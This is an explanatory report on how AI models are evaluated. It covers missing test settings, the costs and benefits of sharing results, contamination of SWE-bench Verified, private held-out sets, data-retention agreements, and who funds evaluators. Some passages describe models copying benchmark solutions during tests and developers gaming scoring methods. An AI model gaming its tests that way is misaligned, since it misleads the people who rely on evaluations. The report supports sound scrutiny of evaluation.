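Researchers can see which settings are missing, while other readers see a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

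In a collection of about 102,000 results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting. Temperature was missing from 93.9%, and no agent result included the plan or limits. In 180 cases where a developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark, developers reported none of the basic settings, while outsiders reported 16.6% of them on average.

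The cards' results come from Every Eval Ever, so these figures do not independently confirm the earlier ones. A missing temperature is a weak sign of carelessness, since some APIs do not let users set it. Even recording all of these fields would not guarantee that someone could repeat the evaluation, because the list leaves out details such as the hardware.

The median benchmark had three of the 28 documentation fields filled in (10.7%). This figure is low partly because the researchers' own collection was incomplete: they had detailed descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. One field, on whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, was new, and nobody had filled it in yet.

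For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organization had reported a score. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Chance could explain some of these differences, especially on small benchmarks, and the 5% threshold doesn't account for it. Without the settings, readers often cannot tell whether a gap comes from chance or a difference in method.

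### One paid run, many users

Hugging Face argues that evaluators keep paying for the same work. A developer tests a model, an academic group repeats part of the test, an auditor runs it again, and a journalist pays a fourth time to check the leaderboard. If n groups need the same run, each run costs C, and preparing the records for release costs P, then sharing saves:

savings = (n − 1) × C − P

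Suppose four groups want the results of a $9,500 PaperBench run, and preparing the records for sharing takes $4,000 of staff time. If one group runs the test and shares its records, the other three avoid spending $28,500, for a net saving of $24,500. For a $13 ScienceAgentBench run, the same preparation would cost about 100 times as much as the three avoided runs. Sharing therefore makes most sense for expensive tests, or when software does nearly all the preparation.

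One group pays the full $13,500 for the PaperBench run, and the other three pay nothing. Batzner and colleagues describe evaluation infrastructure as a public good that everyone needs but nobody has enough incentive to build alone. Hugging Face seems to overstate the savings from reuse when it claims that using each expensive result just twice would save more money than every method of shrinking benchmarks combined. Using a result twice halves the cost per user, but choosing tasks of medium difficulty already cuts the cost of agent tests by a similar factor. Evaluators can both reuse results and choose medium-difficulty tasks.

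Batzner's team estimates that rerunning the roughly 230,000 results in its repository would cost between $4,100 and $368,000, depending on the model's price and whether a judge grades the answers. The calculation assumes 1,000 questions per benchmark and only 20 output tokens per answer. It leaves out agents, long reasoning and repeated runs, so the true cost would be much higher. But the estimate does not measure what the repository saves, because nobody needs to repeat every test, and a total score copied from a paper does not let anyone rescore the answers.

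Researchers can also use stored results to answer questions that the original evaluators did not ask. For example, the method for estimating an MMLU score from 100 questions depended on public results from earlier models. Because the original evaluators have already paid for the baseline, a later group can spend its money on rewording the tasks or testing new scaffolds.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. A growing number of fairness studies use ProPublica's COMPAS data, and any that used the two-year file without correcting it included the same excess of reoffenders. A few independent runs of important tests are therefore worth paying for even when good records exist.

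### The costs of release

Preparing records can take longer than running the test. Batzner and colleagues report that large studies of existing results may need weeks of data preparation before the research can begin. Converters help evaluators who use a common harness, but those with their own software have to write one. Kapoor and colleagues removed redundant entries from their logs before analyzing them, and the maker of the logging software took months to fix a bug in it.

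Storage is usually cheap. At about four characters per token, HAL's 2.5 billion tokens would take up roughly 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Screenshots add to this, and scientific data can be far larger. The Well, the test of physics simulations, has 15 terabytes of data, about 1,500 times as much.

Licenses may prevent an evaluator from publishing everything she used. An agent that searches the web leaves copies of news articles and other copyrighted text in its log, and a benchmark may include documents that its owner lets evaluators use but not republish. Every Eval Ever accepts results from private datasets, so the evaluator can still share the scores. Others can then recompute the average but cannot check whether the grading was correct.

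Protecting privacy can make checking harder too. ProPublica's database describes the criminal records of real people, and a more cautious publisher might have removed the screening dates that Barenstein needed to find the mistake. Where full release would harm people, an evaluator could give the sensitive fields only to approved researchers and publish the rest.

Publishing also lets rivals use work they did not fund. A competitor can copy an evaluator's harness, or publish the most interesting analysis of her data before she does. Every Eval Ever offers co-authorship to major contributors, which benefits an academic more than a company that sells its results. Developers may also train models on released tasks and answers. HAL encrypts its downloads but publishes instructions for decrypting them. Encryption may keep the text out of automated collection, but it will not stop a determined person.

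Openness can make a careful evaluator look worse than a secretive one. The HAL team states on its website that it had to withdraw a set of results. A group that published only scores could have made the same mistake without anyone knowing.

### What records show after a model is withdrawn

After a developer withdraws a proprietary model, anyone with the records can still recompute and rescore its results. An analyst with the score for each task could, for example, drop τ-bench's 24 faulty airline tasks and recalculate an old model's result for free. If only an answer key is wrong, she can grade the stored replies against the corrected one. If the task itself changes, the old replies no longer answer it, and the withdrawn model can't be included in the comparison.

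A researcher can search old logs for leaked answers or dangerous actions that nobody looked for at the time. But she can't use them to find out how the model would have handled a reworded request or a better scaffold. She also can't estimate the model's consistency if the evaluator saved only one attempt at each task.

Batzner and colleagues tested how much old records can explain. They took HELM's published results for three open-weight models on 14 benchmarks and ran the tests again. Because these models were still available, the team could compare the old replies with new ones. It found three different reasons for disagreement:

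- **Different questions.** One benchmark asks whether two product listings describe the same item. The old and new tests each had 1,000 questions with the same numbering, but not one question matched. A newer version of a data-processing program had put the listings in a different order before the harness drew its sample.
- **Chance.** On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the old and new scores for individual questions agreed about 92% of the time. If a model has a chance p of passing a question, two independent attempts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For p = 4% or 96%, this is 92%, so random variation alone could produce that level of agreement.
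- **Deleted replies.** On a reasoning test, a model called Pythia had officially scored zero, and its stored replies were empty. In fact it had answered, but every reply began with a line break, which the harness treated as a signal to stop. The new run used different software to operate the model, and its score was low but above zero.

The team could explain the zero only because HELM had kept the original text in a separate file. From the cleaned-up replies alone, it would have seemed that Pythia had given no answer. Evaluators should therefore keep both the raw output and the graded version when nobody can run the model again.

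## Tests that cannot be fully published

Evaluators have two main reasons to keep part of a test secret. First, if the tasks are public, developers may train models on them, by accident or on purpose, which makes the scores a less reliable measure of ability. Second, some tasks could help someone cause harm. For example, a test of whether a model can break into a power company's network needs an answer key, and a good answer key would give an attacker instructions, as would the record of a successful run.

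Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators may want to hide their scoring method too. If a developer knows that an evaluator will score its fraud detector only on the share of frauds it catches, the developer can get 100% by making the detector flag every payment. Volkswagen gamed emissions tests in a similar way, with car software that recognized an official test from the steering wheel's position, the speed and other readings. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

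### How contamination happens

Contamination is the presence of test tasks or answers in a model's training data, and it can happen without anyone intending to cheat. An evaluator may build tasks from public material or post finished tasks, which people then copy into code repositories, papers and forum posts. Developers collect such text in bulk, and a model trained on it may learn an answer or a detail that makes the answer easier to find.

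Models can also find answers during the test. The agents that Kapoor and colleagues studied found them on the web. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Evaluators can prevent this by removing those records and blocking websites, but they can't remove what a model learned in training.

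SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, was especially exposed. Its 500 tasks are real problems from 12 open-source projects, and the original repairs have been public all along. The model receives a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the repair, and must write a solution that passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI released this version of the benchmark in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it 18 months later, for reasons it gives in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

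The company first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task's tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not ask for. The model's reasoning included the possibility that the setting had been added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software, a detail that appears in the public release notes.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. It gave GPT-5 the correct repair and 15 turns to elicit it from the other model. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not disclosed the answer. All three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini could recite parts of both from only a task's identification number, and Claude quoted a programmer's comment word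 for word.

The benchmark also had faulty tasks. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks (16% of the benchmark). Some tests accepted only one way of writing a correct repair, and others checked for features that the description never mentioned. If a model without inside knowledge failed all the faulty tasks and solved everything else, it would score about 84%. The record was already 80.9%, which left little room for honest improvement.

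OpenAI published examples of strong contamination but did not say how many tasks were affected or measure how far contamination had inflated the scores. The 31 suspicious successes account for 6 points, but some may have been lucky guesses, and memorization could also have helped models on sound tasks. The evidence is still reason enough to distrust small differences between leading models, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* is now labelled "Flawed".

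### Held-out sets and the API

A held-out set is a group of test tasks that the evaluator keeps private. It prevents contamination from public copies. But the evaluator has to send every task to a computer that the developer or its cloud partner controls in order to test a proprietary model through its API.

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzles, calls the set it uses to test commercial models "semi-private". It shares a separate set, used for its competition, with very few trusted parties. ARC Prize requires every company it tests to agree to zero data retention, meaning the company does not store the prompts or replies. It also turns off web search, because a model that searches for help could reveal the puzzle to other websites. It accepts that some tasks may leak anyway and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

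ARC Prize also watches for leaks by comparing scores on its public and semi-private tasks. On ARC-AGI-1 the public tasks are easier, so a shrinking gap between the two scores could mean that developers have trained on the semi-private tasks. This check can detect only large leaks. The semi-private set in ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks, so the standard error of a 50% score is about 4.6 points. A model that had memorized five of those tasks would gain at most 4.2 points, which is easy to mistake for chance.

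### What retention agreements prevent

A provider that promises not to train on data may still store it. OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in, but by default it keeps prompts and replies for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Customers need its approval for zero retention. Even then, it keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and it can withdraw the option for particular models after written notice. Some services, including batch processing, are not eligible, so an evaluator who sends questions in batches to save money gives up zero retention.

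*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in June 2026 ARC Prize declined to run its private tasks on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required 30-day data retention for the model. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic explains that a sophisticated attacker may spread an attack over many sessions and accounts, so software that checks each request and then deletes it will miss the pattern. Anthropic also says that it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. ARC Prize's refusal was therefore a precaution against a leak or a broken promise, and ARC Prize did not need to suspect that Anthropic planned to train on the tasks.

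ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize's policy implies that Anthropic agreed to zero retention before the test. In September, Anthropic began offering zero retention temporarily to eligible customers while it builds a system that stores the logs in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the offer to customers' "own internal business applications", which does not clearly include testing a model and publishing the score, and Anthropic can change or withdraw the offer. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a plan to combine zero retention with monitoring across several requests.

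A zero-retention agreement lowers the chance that an employee reads the tasks or that they end up in a training set by mistake, and it gives the evaluator grounds for complaint if either happens. But the developer's computers still have to process each task, and Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could check whether the developer has kept to the agreement.

### Mutual privacy

The developer has secrets to protect too. Bucknall and colleagues call the combined difficulty a mutual privacy problem, and define it with sets of information:

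P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

M is the model's owner and E is the evaluator. P is what each wants to keep private, and R is what each requires from the other. ∩ means the overlap between two sets, and ≠ ∅ means the overlap is not empty. In words, each side needs something the other wants to keep private.

The developer's secrets include the model's parameters, its training data and the details of its safeguards. Evaluators may want a version without safeguards, to find out the most the model can do. They may also want the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, which give a more precise score with fewer repeated runs. But outsiders can use these probabilities to work out parts of the model's design.

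The tasks are the evaluator's main secret. A developer does not need to read them, but it wants to be sure that she stays within agreed limits and keeps its information safe. The easiest way to check is to watch what she sends, but this reveals the tasks.

Some conflicts have simple solutions. An evaluator needs to know that the model she tested is the one the public uses. To let her check, a developer could give each version an arbitrary identification number that reveals nothing about its design. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that legal agreements could cover the misuse of token probabilities. For the harder conflicts, they consider a trusted intermediary, cryptography and special hardware.

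An intermediary would see both sides' information and tell each only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer has to give up some control, and both sides have to trust the intermediary. Most testing agreements are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. For example, a developer could prove that a particular model produced a set of answers without disclosing the model's parameters. This protects the developer, but the auditing methods that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed still let the developer see the whole test. To protect her test, the evaluator would need a guarantee that the company running the API is not recording her requests, and Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on such a guarantee. This is harder to prove, because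 a correct calculation does not show whether someone also copied the input.

The hardware approach uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The developer sends it an encrypted model, and the evaluator sends it encrypted tasks. Both check which program the enclave will run and release their decryption keys only if they approve it. The program then decrypts the model and tasks inside the enclave, runs the test and releases only the agreed results. In an early demonstration, the method worked for a simple benchmark but revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Testing an agent that works for hours and uses outside websites would be harder, because its requests leave the enclave.

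Some developers argue that they can help evaluators more if they know what the test involves. In 2023, after METR, then part of another organization, tested an Anthropic model, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the testers find more worrying behavior if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer could instead give evaluators more access to the model and more information about it. Evaluators might then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but they would keep more of their independence.

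### Ways to let outsiders check a secret test

An evaluator who has to withhold her tasks can still let others check part of her work. The table covers material she chooses to withhold, not what a developer removes from her report.

| Remedy | What an outside reader can verify | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sample tasks | Whether the published tasks are clear and correctly graded | Whether the hidden tasks are similar |
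| Encrypted run records | Everything in the records, if the reader has the key | Everything, if the reader does not |
| Delayed release | The tasks and grading, after the release | The score, until then |
| Published fingerprint | Whether a file released later is the original | The quality of the test and how the evaluator ran it |
| Trusted inspector | Who inspected the test and what the inspector concluded | The inspector's competence and honesty |

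A sample is most useful if the evaluator doesn't choose it, because she could leave out faulty tasks. She could instead number all her tasks, publish a fingerprint of the full list and then use a public lottery draw to decide which ones to release. If 30% of the tasks were faulty, the chance of finding no faults in a random sample of 20 would be 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1%.

Encryption offers little protection if anyone can get the key, as with HAL's downloads. OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are unusual text that developers can search for to exclude a benchmark from training. Both depend on developers' cooperation. For dangerous material, evaluators have to give the key only to people they have reason to trust.

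Delayed release works well against contamination, because a retired test no longer needs protection. It is less suitable for dangerous tasks, since instructions for an attack may still work years later. Readers also have to wait to check the test, and by the time they find a mistake, buyers may have acted on the score and the developer may have withdrawn the model.

The fingerprint is the output of a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work backward from the string to the file. An evaluator publishes the string before testing. When she later releases the file or shows it to a regulator, anyone who has the file can recompute the string and confirm that she has not changed the tasks or answers. This costs almost nothing, but it doesn't prove that she ran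 the test well, and she could have prepared several sets of tasks and reported only the most convenient one. Short or predictable files need random text added before hashing, or an outsider could guess the contents and check the guess against the string.

An inspector can judge things that a fingerprint can't show, such as whether a question is fair. The value of an inspection depends largely on how closely the inspector looks. A panel of three academics reviews ARC Prize's scoring, security and publication rules, but not every result. Bucknall and colleagues also propose that a public body could accredit evaluators who meet a quality standard. That would help readers decide whom to believe, but it would not confirm any particular score.

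### Whether to trust a private test

Critics of private tests can point to SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, partly because OpenAI had found fewer signs of contamination in it. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. It could audit the benchmark because it had the tasks and the tests. If these had been secret, other developers would have kept reporting scores without knowing about the faults.

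Critics are more concerned when one developer has special access to a private test, which can then give that company an advantage that a public test would give to everyone. Critics of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded, complained about such access.

Supporters of private tests can reply that SWE-bench Verified was open to inspection and still became misleading. OpenAI had three experts check each task before releasing the benchmark, and many people used it afterwards. Openness helped users find faulty tasks, but it also gave the models the answers, and correcting the tasks could not undo that.

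Keeping a test's tasks secret usually doesn't hide their format, so a developer can still train a model on similar tasks. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games, became public. The model scored 30.2%, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 two weeks earlier. The Decoder suggests that targeted training may explain part of the gain. It reports a smaller advantage on a separate private set of puzzle games, where Opus 5 statistically tied with two other models. That comparison does not show that Anthropic trained on ARC Prize's tasks. Practice on similar puzzles can also produce real skill, though that skill may not carry over to other work.

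A test can become easy even if it is kept secret. In September, GPT-6 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3, less than two months after Opus 5 scored 30.2%. Once the leading models solve nearly every task, the evaluator loses little by publishing the tasks, because they no longer distinguish between those models. For ordinary tests of ability, this makes delayed release more attractive than permanent secrecy, because readers may have to take a score on trust for only a few months. An evaluator can reduce the need for trust during those months by publishing a fingerprint of the test and a random sample of its tasks at the start. Dangerous material may have to stay private much longer, so a test that contains it needs an independent inspector with access to the tasks, the replies and the grading.

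## Who pays evaluators, and conflicts of interest

Readers have to trust an evaluator who keeps her tasks private, so many will want to know who pays her. Money can influence an evaluation even if nobody tampers with a score. A donor may pay for tests of one danger and not another, and a developer that dislikes a report may withhold its next model from the evaluator. For most evaluators, however, the public evidence shows only motives for softening findings and does not prove that anyone softened them.

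### The funders behind the tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, identifies who ran each evaluation mentioned in 75 public system cards and who funds those organizations. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations internally, and outsiders ran only about 166, or roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

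The funding comes largely from a small set of foundations, companies and governments. Some names would recur by chance, so the researchers compared the actual pattern with random allocation and found that the funding was significantly more concentrated. This does not show that funders coordinate or that they influence evaluation results. Brundage and colleagues describe a field with only a few specialized private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. If few groups can do the work and few foundations care about it, the same funders will repeatedly support the same evaluators even without coordinating.

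The map also leaves out any outside test that a developer chose not to mention, because developers write the system cards. It can include only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, and their disclosures vary. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more and may omit paid projects worth less than $30,000. It gives amounts for nearly all the donations but for none of the paid projects, so outsiders can't work out what share of Epoch AI's income comes from developers. METR acknowledges using free tokens but does not give their value.

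Contracts keep some funding secret for a time. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, but for several weeks in late 2024, anyone tracing the benchmark's funding would have missed this. Hidden funding could bias the study's main result, its measure of funding concentration, in either direction. The true concentration is higher than measured if the missing money comes from the same few sources, and lower if it comes from many small donors.

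### What donors choose to fund

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Packard Foundation, Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR names these supporters but doesn't say how much each gave, so readers can't tell how much it depends on any one of them.

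Epoch AI relies heavily on one donor, Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Epoch AI has disclosed the amounts of donations totaling about $50.1 million since 2022, and Coefficient gave $47.8 million of that, or 96%. Coefficient's largest grant, $22.7 million in October 2026, was nearly half the total. These figures exclude income from Epoch AI's paid work, so Coefficient's share of its total income is lower.

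A donor this large clearly affects which tests exist. In a 2025 call for proposals on AI evaluation, Open Philanthropy offered grants that were typically between $200,000 and $5 million. New benchmarks had to test agents on abilities relevant to a global catastrophe, such as automating AI research or carrying out cyberattacks. A benchmark of chatbots' answers about voting deadlines, for example, would not have qualified. Grants from an earlier call, in 2023, paid for benchmarks that the British and American government institutes later used to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

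This influence affects which subjects are tested, but it does not show that the donor changed any result. It may also correct a bias in the market. One employee told Reuel and colleagues that developers often skip tests that bring them no commercial or regulatory benefit. Few customers would pay to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, so a foundation that pays for such a test is filling a gap. However, evaluators who study less dramatic problems, such as unequal treatment of users, have to find money elsewhere.

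Donors who worry about catastrophes might also prefer alarming results, since these justify further grants. Developers would not necessarily object, because a test that finds dangerous abilities also advertises a powerful model. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have used somewhat frightening results to their advantage, for example by choosing which findings to feature in their system cards. It is therefore hard to predict even the direction in which financial interests would bias a finding. A developer might welcome a high score for hacking ability but want a reassuring verdict on its safeguards.

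### Donors with a stake in a developer

Coefficient Giving directs the donations of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple have given away more than $4 billion, according to The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna*. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017 and that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Neither the couple nor the foundation owns a stake in OpenAI.

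In early 2025, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna said this would let them put any significant return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million in November 2025 and later put it at no more than 0.8% of the company, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. At Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation when it went public in 2026, 0.8% would be worth $12 billion. Even a tenth of that would be twice the roughly $600 million the couple gave away in fiscal 2025.

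The transfer means that the couple can't spend the gains on themselves, but their philanthropy still benefits from Anthropic's success because the vehicle has more to give away if the shares rise. There are also personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Transformer discloses in the article that Coefficient is its main funder.

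The records establish that Coefficient supplies most of Epoch AI's donations, that Coefficient's founding donors placed Anthropic shares in a nonprofit vehicle, and that Epoch AI tests Anthropic's models. None of these records shows an effect on a score. Epoch AI responds to such concerns by saying that it asks for full editorial independence over anything it publishes, whoever pays.

The case against METR is weaker. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested METR as an embedded evaluator. A widely shared post then alleged that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund METR, and Protos reported the claim without checking it. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and brought "no personal benefit". Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient. METR's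 list of supporters includes neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures, but it ends by mentioning many others, so it does not rule out a connection.

Anthropic's staff may soon become important donors. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price of the stock market debut, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. METR now refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In an earlier discussion of its fundraising, METR was open to gifts from such employees, provided that senior decision-makers were excluded and the gifts made up less than half of its funding.

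The stricter rule may still leave a gap, because METR takes money from pooled funds, whose managers combine many people's gifts and choose where to spend them. If an Anthropic employee gives to such a fund and its managers pick METR, it is unclear whether the rule applies. To close the gap, METR could ask each fund what share of its money comes from developers' staff.

### Government contracts and developers' fees

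Governments pay some of the same evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute helps fund METR, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical help with assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Epoch AI has advised the European AI Office and Britain's technology ministry. This income makes evaluators less dependent on developers and foundations, but it can reduce openness. Epoch AI, for example, prefers to publish its work but makes exceptions for some advice to governments on sensitive topics.

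Developers' fees create a more direct conflict. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers all its third-party assessors compensation in cash, API credits or both, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the results. This rule prevents direct payment for favorable results, but assessors can still hope for further work. Suppose a firm earns $200,000 for each of four tests a year. If its first report is unfavorable, OpenAI still pays for that test, but the firm could lose $600,000 of later work.

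Evaluators disagree about whether to accept payment for evaluations. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in older and larger industries, and Apollo generally asks clients for the market rate. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments. AVERI, Miles Brundage's auditing organization, is taking none for its audit of Google DeepMind, according to a reply from Brundage quoted in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

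| Evaluator | What it accepts from developers | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Access to models and free tokens | Payment, and donations from frontier companies' employees |
| AVERI | API credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab | Cash from frontier companies and their executives |
| Apollo Research | Fees at market rates | Fees that depend on results, and separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates |
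| Epoch AI | Fees for tests, benchmarks and research | No type of payment, but it weighs editorial independence before taking a project |

Apollo's ban on separate grants is useful because a grant has no agreed price. A developer can't easily hide a reward in a $200,000 testing fee, but it could give the same evaluator $2 million for general research. Apollo also keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. Epoch AI invests part of its own funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It says the gains would give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. The holdings are part of a diversified portfolio, so one benchmark score would hardly affect their value, but they give Epoch a small interest in the industry's success.

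A company can also try to buy its evaluator. In November 2026, OpenAI chose Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, as one of four embedded assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz also compares Goodfire's assignment to contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire now knows that a good relationship with OpenAI could be worth billions of dollars.

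A developer can still influence an evaluator that refuses its payment. In 2025, METR reviewed the methods OpenAI had used to estimate the dangers of its open-weight model gpt-oss. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI's check before publication led to one material edit and changed none of the conclusions. OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison between a published OpenAI paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. OpenAI could ask for this edit because it controlled confidential information, and it would have had that control whether or not it paid METR.

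### Free tokens and early access

API credits from a developer let evaluators run tests they could not otherwise afford, but the developer decides whether to renew them. This matters more for evaluators with little other income. Testing one new model a month can cost more than $100,000 a year, even without repeated runs. A university group with a $50,000 grant could not do this without credits, so a developer could end the project by withdrawing them.

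METR is in a stronger position and could probably pay for ordinary testing itself. Running every test eight times, at the cost of a leading model, would come to about $1.7 million a year. That is a small part of the $71 million its donors have committed, even if they spread the money over several years. However, METR also uses the free tokens for research and engineering, which may consume far more.

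A donor can reduce evaluators' need for credits by paying for computing directly. In July 2026, Coefficient gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing, which would cover about 60 full runs of the Intelligence Index at the launch cost of Claude Fable 5.

Only the developer can grant access to a model before release, so donors cannot buy that access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with a developer. The other three covered open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, which METR could evaluate without the developers' help.

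METR sometimes tests models after release without their developers' involvement, and it could still produce its main findings about a model after a falling-out with the company. But it would lose the chance to warn the public before a launch. In the same discussion of its fundraising, METR acknowledged that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free model access as an example. This acknowledgment does not show that access has changed a score.

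### Selling tests to the companies on the leaderboard

Commercial trackers have customers as well as readers. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis announced that it had "supported Anthropic to evaluate" Claude Opus 5 before release, without saying whether Anthropic had paid (*Opus 5*, 2026). The model narrowly took first place on the company's Intelligence Index.

Early access is valuable to a tracker even without a fee, because the tracker can publish its scores on launch day, when interest is greatest, while a competitor without access can only start testing then. The tracker therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Yet the same announcement reported that, on a test of factual knowledge, Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain than its predecessor did, and that its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Publishing these results counts against the idea that Artificial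 Analysis hid unfavorable ones, though readers can't know what it would have done if the model had performed badly overall.

LMArena, a platform that ranks models by its users' preferences, openly sells to the companies it ranks. In a press release, LMArena (2026) said that it earns revenue from evaluation services for AI labs and other businesses, and that it works with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Customers were spending at a rate of more than $30 million a year in December 2025, less than four months after the service launched. Investors then put in $150 million, valuing the company at $1.7 billion.

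In its defense, LMArena says that its methods are transparent and open-source and that its results come from millions of users. This makes it harder to alter a ranking secretly, but does not address the risk that paying customers may learn how to score well. LMArena says developers use its evaluations to improve their models. A model could rise in the ranking because it has become more useful, or because its developer has learned what LMArena's users like. If only customers receive the detailed results, they have an advantage over rivals even when LMArena counts every vote honestly.

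Epoch AI also does paid work for developers. It evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025, and in 2026 it tested Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath. It says that it charges at least as much as industry consultants so that donations do not subsidize companies, and that it spends any profit mainly on public research. METR, another evaluator, has also paid Epoch AI for work on a software engineering benchmark.

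### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.

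More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. They signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and The Decoder reported that most believed only Epoch AI would use them. Epoch AI's contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, but many never learned this. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly.

Epoch AI asked for that permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but did not receive it until shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model in December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2%. Around the same time, Epoch AI thanked OpenAI for its support in a footnote added to the fifth update of its paper, but did not mention there that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the answers.

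The arrangement became widely known in January 2025 through a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Fortune covered the criticism in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025). In a reply on LessWrong, Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. It said OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train on them. It also admitted that it should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable part of the contract.

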